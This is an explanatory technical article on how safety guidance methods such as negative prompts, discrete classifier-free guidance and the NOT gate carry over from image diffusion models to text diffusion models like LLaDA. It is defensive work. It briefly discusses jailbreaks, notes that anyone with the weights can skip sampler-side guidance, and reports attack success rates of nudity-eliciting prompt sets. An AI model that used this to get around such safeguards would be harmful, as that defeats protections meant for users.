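# Carrying safety guidance from image diffusion models over to text diffusion models

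## How image and text diffusion models generate

A diffusion model generates data with a neural network trained to recover clean examples from corrupted ones. It starts from pure noise and cleans it up over a series of steps. Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, work this way, and several large language models have done so since 2025. An ordinary language model is autoregressive, meaning it writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, from left to right. A text diffusion model instead starts with a fully corrupted sequence of tokens and turns it into text over many steps, working on many positions at once.

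Safety guidance techniques alter a diffusion model's generation steps to avoid unwanted content, such as nudity or gore in images, or abuse and instructions for crime in text. Researchers developed most of these techniques for images. Text needs its own versions because a token can only be kept or replaced, not shifted by tiny amounts like the numbers that make up an image.

### Noise on images and noise on tokens

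Every diffusion model has a forward process, a fixed recipe for corrupting data, and a reverse process, which undoes the corruption and which the network has to learn. Image systems such as Stable Diffusion apply the recipe to latents, compressed numerical codes that a separate decoder later turns into pixels. The forward process mixes the clean latent $z_0$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, random numbers drawn from a bell curve:

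$$z_t = a_t z_0 + b_t \varepsilon$$

As time $t$ runs from 0 to 1, $a_t$ shrinks towards zero and $b_t$ grows, until only noise remains. To reverse this, a network called the denoiser predicts the clean latent from $z_t$. A sampler then moves the latent a short way towards that prediction and runs the denoiser again. Any number in the latent can change at any step, so later steps can still correct an early mistake.

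Some early text diffusion models kept the Gaussian noise. They represented each token as a point in a continuous space, denoised there, and rounded the result to the nearest real token. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), real tokens fill a tiny part of that space, so denoising often drifted into the empty regions between them, and rounding from there gave unrelated words.

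Current models mostly corrupt the tokens directly. Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models*, write the recipe for one token as

$$q(x_t \mid x_0) = \mathrm{Cat}\big(x_t;\ \alpha_t x_0 + (1-\alpha_t)\,\pi\big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean token, written as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary, and Cat means "draw one token with these probabilities". The token stays the same with probability $\alpha_t$ and otherwise is replaced by one drawn from $\pi$. The number $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases.

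The choice of $\pi$ separates two families. In masked diffusion, $\pi$ puts all its weight on a special mask symbol, so a lost token becomes a blank. In uniform-state diffusion, $\pi$ spreads its weight evenly over the vocabulary, so a lost token becomes a random one. With $\alpha_t = 0.6$, a ten-word sentence keeps about six of its words. Masked diffusion replaces the other four with visible blanks, while uniform-state diffusion replaces them with unmarked wrong words. The uniform-state denoiser therefore has to find the wrong words as well as correct them.

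### What the denoiser predicts

A text denoiser reads the whole corrupted sequence and returns a probability vector for each position, with one number for every token in the vocabulary. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter masked model trained from scratch. Its vocabulary has 126,464 entries, so a five-token sentence yields five vectors of that length. Nie and colleagues masked a random share of the tokens in each training text and trained the model to assign high probability to the true token at each masked position.

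An image denoiser estimates the average of all the clean latents that could lie behind the noisy one. A text denoiser's output can be read the same way. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026) point out in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* that when each token is written as a vector of zeros and a single 1, the average is the probability vector that the denoiser outputs. Formulas that combine averages can therefore carry over from images to text with little change on paper.

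An image sampler uses the predicted average directly, so a small change in the average produces a small change in the picture, but a text sampler has to pick one token from the predicted vector. If a safety method cuts the probability of a harmful word from 0.9 to 0.6, a sampler that always picks the most likely token will still write that word. Small changes that would add up over the steps of generating an image can therefore leave a text unchanged.

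### Five words in three steps

For masked diffusion the reverse step is short. Going from time $t$ to an earlier time $s$, the sampler copies every token that is already visible. It turns each mask into a token with probability

$$\frac{\alpha_s - \alpha_t}{1 - \alpha_t}$$

drawing that token from the denoiser's vector for the position, and otherwise leaves the mask in place. LLaDA uses $\alpha_t = 1 - t$, which simplifies the probability to $(t-s)/t$. With three equal steps, a sentence might develop like this, where □ stands for the mask symbol:

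| Step | Time | Chance that a mask becomes a token | Sequence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | | □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | 1 to 2/3 | 1/3 | □ flew to □ □ |
| 2 | 2/3 to 1/3 | 1/2 | She flew to □ □ |
| 3 | 1/3 to 0 | 1 | She flew to New York |

In the last step, the sampler fills the fourth and fifth positions at once, drawing each word independently. Suppose the denoiser gives "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each in the fourth position, and "York" and "Angeles" one half each in the fifth. Both probability vectors are sensible, but half of all runs will end in "New Angeles" or "Los York", because each draw depends only on the sequence as it stood before the step. One extra step would solve the problem, because the denoiser could then use the fourth word to predict the fifth.

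This is why text diffusion trades speed against quality. In the *dOPSD* (2026) experiments, revealing more than one token per step degraded quality sharply, so nearly all the runs used one step per token. Independence also matters for safety, because a phrase can be harmful even when none of its words is, and separate vectors have no entry for phrases.

The word "flew" appears in step 1, and every later step copies it. Masked diffusion keeps revealed tokens this way because its forward process can turn a token into a mask but never into another token. During training, any token visible at time $t$ is therefore the original and needs no correction. During generation, however, a visible token is only the model's earlier guess, and the sampler keeps it even when the rest of the sentence makes it look wrong. Such a token is a fixed token. It stays unless an added procedure performs remasking,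 which turns revealed tokens back into masks so that the model predicts them again.

### How LLaDA and Dream choose positions

The formula above picks the positions to reveal at random. LLaDA and the 7-billion-parameter masked model Dream (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025, *Dream 7B*) rank the positions instead. According to *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026), their samplers differ from the standard reverse step only in this respect.

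At each step, LLaDA predicts a token for every masked position and uses the token's probability as its confidence. It keeps the most confident predictions and remasks the rest, a share of $s/t$. In a step from $t = 0.5$ to $s = 0.25$, for example, it keeps the more confident half. Nie and colleagues call this "low-confidence remasking", a name that can be confusing because the model remasks only positions it filled in the same step. It treats tokens from earlier steps as fully certain and keeps them.

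The instruction-tuned version of LLaDA can also divide its answer into blocks and finish them from left to right, applying the ranking within each block. Every token in the first block is fixed before the second block begins.

Dream usually ranks positions by entropy, a measure of how widely a probability vector spreads its weight. When nearly all the weight is on one token, entropy is low and Dream reveals that position early. Users can set the number of steps and change the order, from nearly left-to-right to random. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, Ye and colleagues found that Dream with 5 to 20 steps was both faster and more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B, the autoregressive model they had built it from.

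### Models that can revise

A uniform-state model has no mask symbol, and so no point at which a token becomes final. Its reverse step follows from Bayes' rule. In the derivation by Schiff and colleagues, the probability that a position holds token $v$ at the less noisy time $s$ is proportional to

$$\Big[\tfrac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_s}\,\mathbf{1}\{v = x_t\} + \big(1 - \tfrac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_s}\big)\tfrac{1}{K}\Big]\cdot\Big[\alpha_s\,\hat p(v) + (1-\alpha_s)\tfrac{1}{K}\Big]$$

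where $K$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\hat p(v)$ is the denoiser's probability for $v$. The left bracket measures how easily $v$ could have turned into the token now in place, and the right bracket how plausible $v$ is at the lower noise level. Before the final step neither can reach zero, so any token can replace any other.

Suppose $\alpha$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in one step and the denoiser gives the current token a probability of zero. Under the formula, the token stays with a probability of about one third, and later steps can still remove it. A masked model would keep it with certainty. Schiff and colleagues argue for this reason that uniform-state models are easier to guide. They also acknowledge that masked models had been better at modelling language, which helps to explain why most large text diffusion models are masked.

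DiffusionGemma is probably the largest uniform-state model with public weights. It generates text in blocks of 256 tokens, called canvases, which start out random. At each step, it accepts tokens in order of increasing entropy until their combined entropy reaches a set budget, then fills all other positions with new random tokens. It can change accepted tokens in later steps until the canvas is complete, after which they are fixed. Each canvas takes about 12 steps on average and at most 48.

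The standard masked sampler never changes a revealed token, but some masked models now can. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a masked model to overwrite its own tokens as well as fill in blanks. The sampler fills a mask when the probability of the denoiser's top candidate exceeds one threshold, and replaces a visible token when a different candidate's probability exceeds a second threshold. An optional setting extends the editing to earlier blocks. The model can therefore draft quickly and correct errors later. The 100-billion-parameter version averaged 72.3 on a set of benchmarks at 5.9 tokens per pass, compared with 73.5 at 3.6 tokens per pass with more careful settings.

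### Guidance

Guidance means changing the model's prediction at each denoising step to favour or avoid some property, without retraining. An added source, such as a second prompt, a classifier or a collection of examples, determines the direction of the change, and a number called the guidance scale sets its strength. For images, guidance shifts the prediction by a vector, often derived from the gradient of a classifier's score, which is the direction in which a small change to the noisy image would raise that score most. Tokens can't change by small amounts, so, as Schiff and colleagues explain, a gradient with respect to them is undefined. Text guidance instead raises some entries of the probability vectors, lowers others and rescales each vector to sum to one. The sampler then draws from the result.

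Yusuf, Jiang and Park give the usual case for steering during generation. Retraining a large model for safety is expensive, and many people work with frozen copies that they did not train. Guidance leaves the weights as they are, so when the rules change, an operator can just replace the list of unsafe examples. It also acts before the output exists, whereas a filter can only accept or reject a finished text. But guidance has to evaluate a draft that may be mostly blanks or random words, while a filter evaluates the actual sentence. Guidance is also part of the sampler, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

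### The models and their status in late 2026

Five models recur in the experiments on text. "Masked" and "uniform-state" refer to the corruption they learned to reverse.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | masked | 0.1 to 0.2 billion | research model by Sahoo and colleagues, 2024 |
| LLaDA | masked | 8 billion | trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens |
| Dream | masked | 7 billion | built from Qwen2.5 with 580 billion tokens of further training data |
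| UDLM | uniform-state | 0.1 to 0.2 billion | research model by Schiff and colleagues |
| Duo | uniform-state | 0.1 to 0.2 billion | research model by Sahoo and colleagues, 2025 |

LLaDA and Dream each come in a Base version, which continues the text it receives, and an Instruct version, which is trained further to answer requests. Experiments on toxic continuations can use the Base versions. Experiments on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, need the Instruct versions because they require a model that refuses some requests. All the uniform-state models in the table are tiny, so a difference between LLaDA and Duo may come from size as easily as from the type of corruption.

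None of the five is the newest of its kind. DiffusionGemma, a newer text diffusion model, came out on 10 June 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It has 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active at a time, and generates roughly 1,500 tokens per second on a single high-end graphics processor. *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) presents the model as experimental and recommends the autoregressive Gemma 4 where quality matters most.

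Bie and colleagues released LLaDA2.1 in February 2026 in two sizes, with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters. Its successor, LLaDA2.2, keeps those sizes and can also insert and delete tokens, according to LLM Reference's *LLaDA2.2 Models by InclusionAI* (2026). Separately, *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) introduced iLLaDA, a stronger 8-billion-parameter masked model, again trained from scratch.

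Companies also sell text diffusion models. The start-up Inception launched Mercury in February 2025, and its *The Next Step for dLLMs* describes Mercury as the first commercially available diffusion language model. Mercury 2, aimed at coding, voice and search products, followed in February 2026, and Microsoft Azure's *Mercury 2* page lists it as generally available. Inception offers the latest version through its own interface and two other providers, according to *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, which also mentions a larger model in training. Neither Mercury nor Google's Gemini Diffusion has public weights, and the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* lists both among the models behind proprietary interfaces. Guidance requires access to the probability vectors at every step, so outside researchers can test it on LLaDA or DiffusionGemma, but only Inception and Google can test it on their own models,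 Mercury and Gemini Diffusion.

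## Steering away from content with a second prompt

An operator can steer a diffusion model away from unwanted content by describing it in a negative prompt, such as "nudity, violence". At every step, the sampler runs the denoiser with the negative prompt as well as with the user's, then shifts the prediction away from what the negative prompt contributed. This requires no classifier or examples. The shift works differently for images and for text, and the difference matters most when the guidance is strong.

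### Negative prompts for images

Negative prompts grew out of classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced in 2021 to make images follow their prompts more closely. The idea is to favour images that a classifier would match to the prompt $c$. By Bayes' rule, the classifier's probability is proportional to $p(z \mid c)/p(z)$, so a model that can predict both with and without the prompt can stand in for the classifier. One network can do both if its developers drop the prompt at random during training. With $\hat z(c)$ for the denoiser's prediction given the prompt and $\hat z(\varnothing)$ for its prediction without one, the guided prediction is

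$$\hat z_{\text{guided}} = \hat z(\varnothing) + \gamma\,\big[\hat z(c) - \hat z(\varnothing)\big]$$

A guidance scale $\gamma$ of 1 gives the ordinary prompted prediction, and larger values go past it in the same direction.

A negative prompt $u$ reverses the direction. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, give the usual form, which here becomes

$$\hat z_{\text{guided}} = \hat z(c) - \lambda\,\big[\hat z(u) - \hat z(\varnothing)\big]$$

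The bracketed term is the direction in which the unwanted concept shifts the image, and $\lambda$ sets how much of it to subtract. A common variant replaces $\hat z(\varnothing)$ in the bracket with $\hat z(c)$, so that the direction is measured from the user's prompt.

With a fixed $\lambda$, the push is equally strong at every step and for every image. Choi and colleagues point out that this distorts images in which the concept never appears, yet often fails to stop prompts written to evade the guidance. The formula still always returns something the sampler can use, because any list of numbers is a possible latent. Probabilities are more constrained, since they can't be negative and have to sum to one.

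### Multiplying probabilities

Schiff and colleagues avoid negative probabilities by working with logarithms. Their discrete classifier-free guidance, or D-CFG, adds and subtracts log-probabilities, which amounts to multiplying powers of the probabilities themselves. For token $v$ at one position,

$$\tilde p(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p(v \mid c)^{\gamma}\; p(v)^{1-\gamma}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by it makes the result sum to one. The sampler does this separately at each position, which keeps the sum short. As with images, the model learns to predict without the condition because the developers drop or mask it at random during training.

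For a negative prompt, let $p(v)$ be the token's probability under the user's prompt and $n(v)$ its probability under the unwanted one. Setting $\gamma$ to $-\lambda$ gives

$$\tilde p(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\frac{p(v)^{1+\lambda}}{n(v)^{\lambda}} = \frac{1}{Z}\; p(v)\left(\frac{p(v)}{n(v)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

The last form multiplies each token's ordinary probability by the ratio $p/n$ raised to a power set by the scale, so tokens that the unwanted prompt makes more likely lose weight and the others gain.

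Schiff and colleagues tested D-CFG as positive guidance, towards a chosen class. They generated DNA sequences of 32,768 letters for ten species and used a classifier to check whether each sequence matched the requested species. Raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 3 increased the uniform-state model's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, from 0.91 to 0.94. The masked model's score rose from 0.88 to 0.91 at $\gamma = 2$, then fell to 0.78 at $\gamma = 3$. Both models' sequences were less realistic at $\gamma = 3$ than at $\gamma = 1$. A second classifier, trained to tell generated sequences from real ones, scored about 0.5 at $\gamma = 1$, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. At $\gamma = 3$ it scored 0.87 for the uniform-state model and 0.93 for the masked one.

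These results fit the argument that models able to revise their tokens are easier to guide, but the ranking reversed on small images converted to tokens. Guidance cut the masked model's FID, a distance between generated and real images, from 33.75 to 15.56, while the uniform-state model's FID fell only from 33.65 to 23.21.

### A four-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. Token A is typical of the unwanted concept, B and C are ordinary alternatives, and D is a rare token that makes no sense in the sentence. The table compares subtraction, as used in image models, with multiplication at two scales.

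| Token | User's prompt, $p$ | Unwanted prompt, $n$ | $p/n$ | Subtracting, $3p-2n$ | Multiplying, $\lambda=1$ ($p^2/n$) | Multiplying, $\lambda=2$ ($p^3/n^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.625 | −0.1 | 18.3% | 1.4% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.7 | 52.7% | 19.7% |
| C | 0.199 | 0.09999 | 1.99 | 0.397 | 23.2% | 5.8% |
| D | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 0.003 | 5.9% | 73.1% |

Subtraction with $\lambda = 2$ gives A a probability of −0.1, which no sampler can use. Multiplication gives valid probabilities and cuts A from 50% to 1.4%, as intended, but it also raises D from 0.1% to 73%. This happens because the unwanted prompt makes D a hundred times less likely than the other prompt does, and the formula squares that ratio, even though D is very unlikely under both prompts.

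Strong negative guidance therefore promotes rare tokens. In this example, D becomes the most likely token once $\lambda$ passes about 1.6, and at higher scales it takes almost all the probability. The result looks much better at $\lambda = 1$, where B is the most likely token and A falls to 18%, but D still has a probability of nearly 6%. If twenty positions in an answer had these probabilities, about 70% of answers would contain at least one nonsense token.

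The outcome also depends on very small probabilities, which a model has little reason to estimate well. If D's probability under the unwanted prompt were 0.0001 instead of 0.00001, its final probability at $\lambda = 2$ would be below 3% instead of 73%. LLaDA's vocabulary has more than a hundred thousand tokens, most of them very unlikely at any given position, so there are many chances for such an error. A sampler can limit the damage by discarding every token that is very unlikely under the user's prompt before applying guidance, which would remove D in this example.

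Low-confidence remasking could worsen the problem. If the sampler ranks positions by their guided probabilities, 73% counts as high confidence, so the sampler would reveal D early. In standard masked diffusion, D could not change afterward.

### Guiding the rates

Hunter Nisonoff and colleagues proposed another token form in 2024. It changes the rate at which one token turns into another, meaning the chance per unit of time over a very short interval. He, Rojas and Tao (2025), in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, give the guided rate as a product of powers, like the one in D-CFG:

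$$\tilde R(\text{mask} \to v) = R(\text{mask} \to v \mid c)^{\gamma}\; R(\text{mask} \to v)^{1-\gamma}$$

In masked diffusion, each ordinary rate is the denoiser's probability for $v$ times a speed that is the same for all tokens. The guided rates therefore favour the same tokens as D-CFG, but they are not rescaled to their original total. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (Rojas, Lai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the sum $Z$ multiplies the speed, so guidance changes how quickly masks disappear as well as which tokens replace them.

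In the four-token example, $Z$ is 1.7 at $\lambda = 1$ and 13.7 at $\lambda = 2$. If every position had these probabilities throughout, an unguided sampler with LLaDA's noise schedule would still have 90% of its masks after a tenth of the process, while one guided at $\lambda = 2$ would have 24%. In large steps, the guided sampler would reveal many tokens at once, which is how "New Angeles" arose. D-CFG has a milder version of the problem when the sampler applies it to the whole step, including the option of leaving a token masked. A mask with a one-in-three chance of becoming a token would have an 87% chance at $\lambda = 2$. According to Rojas and colleagues, the two forms become identical as the steps get smaller.

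They fix this by dividing the guided rates by $Z$, a one-line change to the code. They tested it on ImageNet pictures with 50 sampling steps and found that omitting this step could substantially reduce image quality. For text, they tested LLaDA's Instruct version on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with a simple sampler that revealed tokens at random positions and never remasked them. Dividing by $Z$ improved the results at every guidance scale. LLaDA's usual sampler doesn't have the speed problem, because a schedule sets how many tokens it reveals at each step.

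### What to compare the negative prompt with

Guidance needs a baseline prediction to measure the unwanted concept against. Masked diffusion models can easily provide one by replacing every prompt token with a mask and predicting the answer without access to the prompt. This needs no special training, because fully masked text is just another corrupted input. Amplifying the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt makes the answer follow the prompt more closely. Some methods for erasing concepts from a model's weights also use the prompt-masked prediction as a training target.

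Koulischer, Van De Velde and colleagues (2026), in *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion*, argue that a masked prompt is the wrong baseline for negative guidance. In their experiments, LLaDA had to write a sentence about a topic such as beverages while avoiding a subcategory such as wine. Their baseline is instead a neutral prompt that describes the task and gives a few example sentences, and their negative prompt adds an instruction to include wine. Because the two prompts differ only in that instruction, guidance pushes away only from its effect. With a masked prompt as the baseline, guidance would also push away from the topic and the required format.

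A negative prompt that is only a list, such as "violence, weapons", differs from the user's request in tone, length and subject, and the ratio $p/n$ reflects all of these differences. If the negative prompt is instead a copy of the user's prompt with the unwanted content added, the two differ mainly in that content, so guidance disturbs the rest of the output less.

### Mixing before or after the noise

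Koulischer and colleagues show that D-CFG isn't equivalent to the image formula, although it looks like a direct translation with log-probabilities in place of predicted latents. The two methods apply guidance at different points relative to the noise.

For images, classifier-free guidance starts from the distribution of noisy samples at each time $t$, known as the noisy marginal. It multiplies the marginals with and without the prompt:

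$$\tilde p_t(z_t) \propto p_t(z_t)^{1-\gamma}\; p_t(z_t \mid c)^{\gamma}$$

The image formula adds predictions because taking the gradient of the logarithm turns the product of distributions into a sum. D-CFG instead corresponds to multiplying the distributions of clean data, $p(x_0)^{1-\gamma}\, p(x_0 \mid c)^{\gamma}$, and then adding noise to the result.

Adding noise before multiplying gives a different result from adding it after. Suppose two tokens each have probability 0.5 in general, but 0.9 and 0.1 under the condition, and $\gamma$ is 2. Multiplying the clean distributions gives the first token a probability of 98.8%. Replacing half of all tokens with uniformly random ones then lowers this to 74.4%. If the noise comes first, the conditional probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3, and multiplying gives the first token 84.5%.

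Image guidance therefore has no single target. The multiplied marginals at different noise levels aren't noisy versions of the same set of images, and researchers have often criticised the method for this. D-CFG does have a target in theory, since Koulischer and colleagues prove that adding log-probabilities yields the exact denoiser for the multiplied data distribution.

Translating the image formula literally would mean adding and subtracting the denoiser's probability vectors, as in the $3p - 2n$ example, which can produce negative probabilities. The logarithmic form avoids this because its final rescaling always returns a valid distribution. Koulischer and colleagues also try to derive the token counterpart of image guidance by adding rates, but their derivation seems to contain a mistake, because it treats a matrix of rates as a single number. For one masked token, adding the rates for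 two conditions reveals each token in proportion to the sum of its probabilities under those conditions, whereas multiplied marginals require the product. The mistake doesn't affect the main finding, which depends only on the fact that the order of multiplying and adding noise matters.

### From single tokens to phrases

The proof that D-CFG has an exact target concerns probabilities for whole sequences, but a real denoiser returns a separate vector for each position. He et al. analyzed how this affects the output of masked diffusion under Nisonoff's form of guidance, assuming a perfect denoiser and infinitely small steps. They found that the sampler produces exactly the multiplied distribution for one token, but generally not for two.

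Suppose the user's prompt makes four phrases equally likely, and the unwanted prompt makes "shoot people" much more likely than the other three. The table shows the result of applying negative guidance with $\lambda = 1$.

| Phrase | User's prompt | Unwanted prompt | Guiding whole phrases | Guiding one token at a time | Revealing both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shoot people | 25% | 70% | 4.5% | 2.5% | 4% |
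| shoot pictures | 25% | 10% | 31.8% | 28.8% | 16% |
| draw people | 25% | 10% | 31.8% | 28.8% | 16% |
| draw pictures | 25% | 10% | 31.8% | 40% | 64% |

Guidance on whole phrases would make the harmful phrase less likely and leave the other three equally likely. But the sampler has to set the probability of "shoot" while the next word is still masked. The unwanted prompt gives "shoot" 80%, compared with 50% under the user's prompt, so guidance lowers it whatever comes next, and "shoot pictures" becomes less likely too. Revealing both words in one step makes this much worse, halving the share of each harmless phrase that contains a suspect word.

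He et al. also describe the effect of strengthening positive guidance. Guidance changes nothing if the requested class shares no outputs with other classes. Otherwise, it moves weight from the shared outputs to those found only in the requested class. In the single-token case, an output that is equally likely to come from another class keeps a quarter of its relative weight at $\gamma = 3$, and its share approaches zero as the scale rises. By the same arithmetic, steering towards "safe" text would suppress harmless sentences that also appear in unsafe text, such as medical or legal descriptions of violence.

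The analysis covers one and two tokens. In its experiments, small trained models suppressed shared outputs as predicted, but at high guidance scales the sampler stopped getting closer to the predicted distribution. He and colleagues suspect that the masks then disappear too abruptly for a sampler with a fixed number of steps. Applying guidance at only some steps, or varying its strength, is another way to limit such effects.

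### The NOT gate

With a fixed scale, the push away from the unwanted content is equally strong whether or not the draft is heading towards it. Koulischer and colleagues derive a self-adjusting scale from an operation they call the NOT gate. The operation's target is the original distribution with the unwanted class removed and everything else in its original proportions.

Let $\rho_t$ be the probability that the current draft will end up in the unwanted class. The denoiser's ordinary prediction $p$ is then an average of two others, the prediction $n$ for drafts that end up in the class and the prediction $g$ for drafts that don't:

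$$p(v) = \rho_t\, n(v) + (1-\rho_t)\, g(v)$$

The sampler needs $g$. Solving for it gives

$$g(v) = \frac{p(v) - \rho_t\, n(v)}{1-\rho_t} = p(v) - \frac{\rho_t}{1-\rho_t}\,\big[n(v) - p(v)\big]$$

The right-hand side is negative guidance by subtraction, and its scale is the odds of the unwanted class. If the class has a 1% probability, the scale is about 0.01 and guidance has little effect. At 50% the scale is 1, and at 90% it is 9. Because the gate subtracts distributions instead of multiplying them, it gives the same result whether it subtracts before or after noise is applied.

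It also explains the negative probability in the four-token example. Since A has a probability of 0.8 in the unwanted class and 0.5 overall, at most 62.5% of drafts can belong to that class. Subtracting with a scale of 2 implies a share of two thirds, which is above that limit. With a share of 50%, which is possible, the gate gives A 20%, B 50%, C 29.8% and D 0.2%, and the rare token does not surge.

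Fixed negative guidance in D-CFG's form targets a distribution proportional to $p(x)\,/\,p(u \mid x)^{\lambda}$, where $p(u \mid x)$ is the probability that text $x$ belongs to the unwanted class. The factor $1/p(u \mid x)^{\lambda}$ keeps growing as $p(u \mid x)$ shrinks. At $\lambda = 2$, it is 10,000 times as large for a text with a 0.01% chance of belonging to the class as for a text with a 1% chance, although both are almost certainly fine. The gate instead multiplies by $1 - p(u \mid x)$, which is 0.9999 for the first text and 0.99 for the second.

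The remaining difficulty is to find $\rho_t$. The sampler starts from an initial guess and updates it after each step by comparing how likely that step was under the two prompts:

$$\log \rho_{\text{new}} = \log \rho_{\text{old}} + \tau\,\big[\log P(\text{step} \mid u) - \log P(\text{step})\big] + \delta$$

In theory $\tau$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0. With those values, if the sampler has just revealed token A, the estimate rises by a factor of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. In practice the raw estimate fluctuates and is overconfident, so Koulischer and colleagues use a $\tau$ below 1 to dampen it. They sometimes add a constant $\delta$ to push the estimate up, and they set the initial strength by hand.

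The estimate gives sensible results on text. With cheese as the class, the word "cheddar" raised the logarithm of the estimate by 2.4 and "Swiss" raised it by 1.4, while "yogurt" lowered it by 6.8. In four tests with two or three possible subcategories, comparing the estimates for each subcategory identified the one the finished sentence belonged to at least 95% of the time.

### Results on digits, antibodies and text

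Koulischer and colleagues first tested the gate on artificial sequences of two symbols, where its output approached the exact target distribution. They then tried it on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, treating each of the 784 pixels as a token. The model had to avoid one digit, and a classifier counted the failures. The gate balanced avoiding the digit with keeping image quality better than fixed negative guidance did. Its guidance scale was highest at the start and then fell roughly exponentially.

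Antibodies were a harder test because the classes differ greatly in size. The human sequences in the training data fall into seven gene families, and three of them make up nearly 95% of the sequences. The table gives the share of generated sequences that belonged to the forbidden family and the Fréchet Protein Distance (FPD), which measures how far the output is from real sequences outside that family. Lower FPD is better.

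| Method | Common families: violations | Common families: FPD | Rare families: violations | Rare families: FPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 27.8% | 0.174 | 3.2% | 0.007 |
| Fixed scale, tuned for common families | 1.3% | 0.104 | 0.2% | 0.326 |
| Fixed scale, tuned for rare families | 18.6% | 0.084 | 1.7% | 0.020 |
| NOT gate, one setting | 1.0% | 0.074 | 1.6% | 0.010 |

The gate cut violations for common families from 27.8% to 1.0%. Koulischer and colleagues tuned a fixed scale to nearly match that figure, but the same scale badly distorted the output when the forbidden family was rare. The gate avoids this by starting from the family's actual frequency, so it steers more strongly away from common families. A text model has no such frequency to use, because nobody knows in advance how often a given request would lead to a forbidden subject.

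For text, Koulischer and colleagues had LLaDA Instruct write sentences for Cognac, a benchmark where the text must cover a topic but avoid one of its subcategories. They compared guidance to a plain instruction in the prompt to avoid the subcategory.

| Method | Correct | Mentions forbidden class | Off topic or badly formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt, no guidance | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Plain instruction to avoid the class | 79% | 10% | 11% |
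| Fixed negative guidance (log-probabilities) | 81% | 6% | 13% |
| NOT gate | 79% | 8% | 14% |

The plain instruction did about as well as either form of guidance. Guidance produced slightly fewer violations but slightly more unusable sentences, and the uncertainty of two or three percentage points on the share of correct answers is too large to separate the three methods. The instruction also takes less compute, because the sampler runs the denoiser once per step instead of twice. The gate's theoretical advantage over a fixed scale did not appear in the results. Koulischer and colleagues recommend the fixed scale for text because it has one setting to tune, while the gate has three.

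The comparison is a limited test of safety. The forbidden subjects were things like wine and sandwiches, the evaluation looked for matching words from a dictionary database, and nobody tried to make the model break the rule. Guidance may be harder to defeat than an instruction, because it acts in the sampler rather than in the prompt, where a hostile user can argue with the instruction, but Cognac doesn't test this.

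### When the gate reacts too late

Koulischer and colleagues identify a more basic weakness, which is that the estimate of $\rho_t$ changes only after the draft does. A word that gives away the class therefore affects the estimate only once the sampler has revealed it. In masked diffusion, the word is fixed by then, so the gate pushes the rest of the sentence away from a subject that the sentence already mentions.

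With a perfect estimate this wouldn't happen. Suppose 20% of drafts will end up being about wine, and the word "wine" has a 50% chance of appearing at some position in those drafts and no chance in the others. Its overall probability there is 10%, and with the correct estimate of 20%, the gate lowers it to zero. If the estimate is 10% instead, the word keeps a probability of 5.6%, and it can't help correct the estimate until it has appeared.

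The estimate is also more often too low than too high. In the text experiments, comparing the neutral and negative prompts mostly lowered the estimate for acceptable sentences and left it almost flat for violations. Text therefore needed the constant upward push, which the digit experiments did without. A version that anticipates telling words is left for future work.

### Dynamic negative guidance in images

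The NOT gate is the token version of dynamic negative guidance, which Felix Koulischer and a partly different team introduced for images in 2025. The image version scales its guidance by the same odds but applies it to the denoiser's predicted noise. According to *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Takagi and Sugiyama, 2026), it estimates these odds by checking after each step whether the new latent is closer to where the unwanted prompt would have sent it or to where the unconditional model would have. The method treats each step as a simple Gaussian jump, and the resulting error has no known bound.

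Errors in the estimate matter most when the unwanted class looks likely. An estimate of 0.90 gives a scale of 9 and an estimate of 0.99 gives 99, so implementations cap the estimate. Choi and colleagues add that the method suits fixed lists of classes better than free-form prompts. "Not a dog" has a clear meaning among the thousand categories of ImageNet, but the opposite of "violence" in an arbitrary picture isn't a single coherent class. The estimate then tends to stay in the middle of its range and gives little indication of when to act.

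Choi and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompt sets that earlier researchers designed to make models generate nudity. Their own method, concept removal guidance, also uses the model's current prediction of the clean image. It scores how close that image is to the unwanted concept and, when the score exceeds a threshold, subtracts in proportion to the excess. The first three columns below give attack success rates on three of the prompt sets. The last gives the FID between guided and unguided images for harmless prompts, where a lower value means that guidance changes the images less.

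| Method | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diff | FID on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | |
| Fixed negative prompt | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 51.7 |
| Dynamic negative guidance | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 56.0 |
| Concept removal guidance | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 36.1 |

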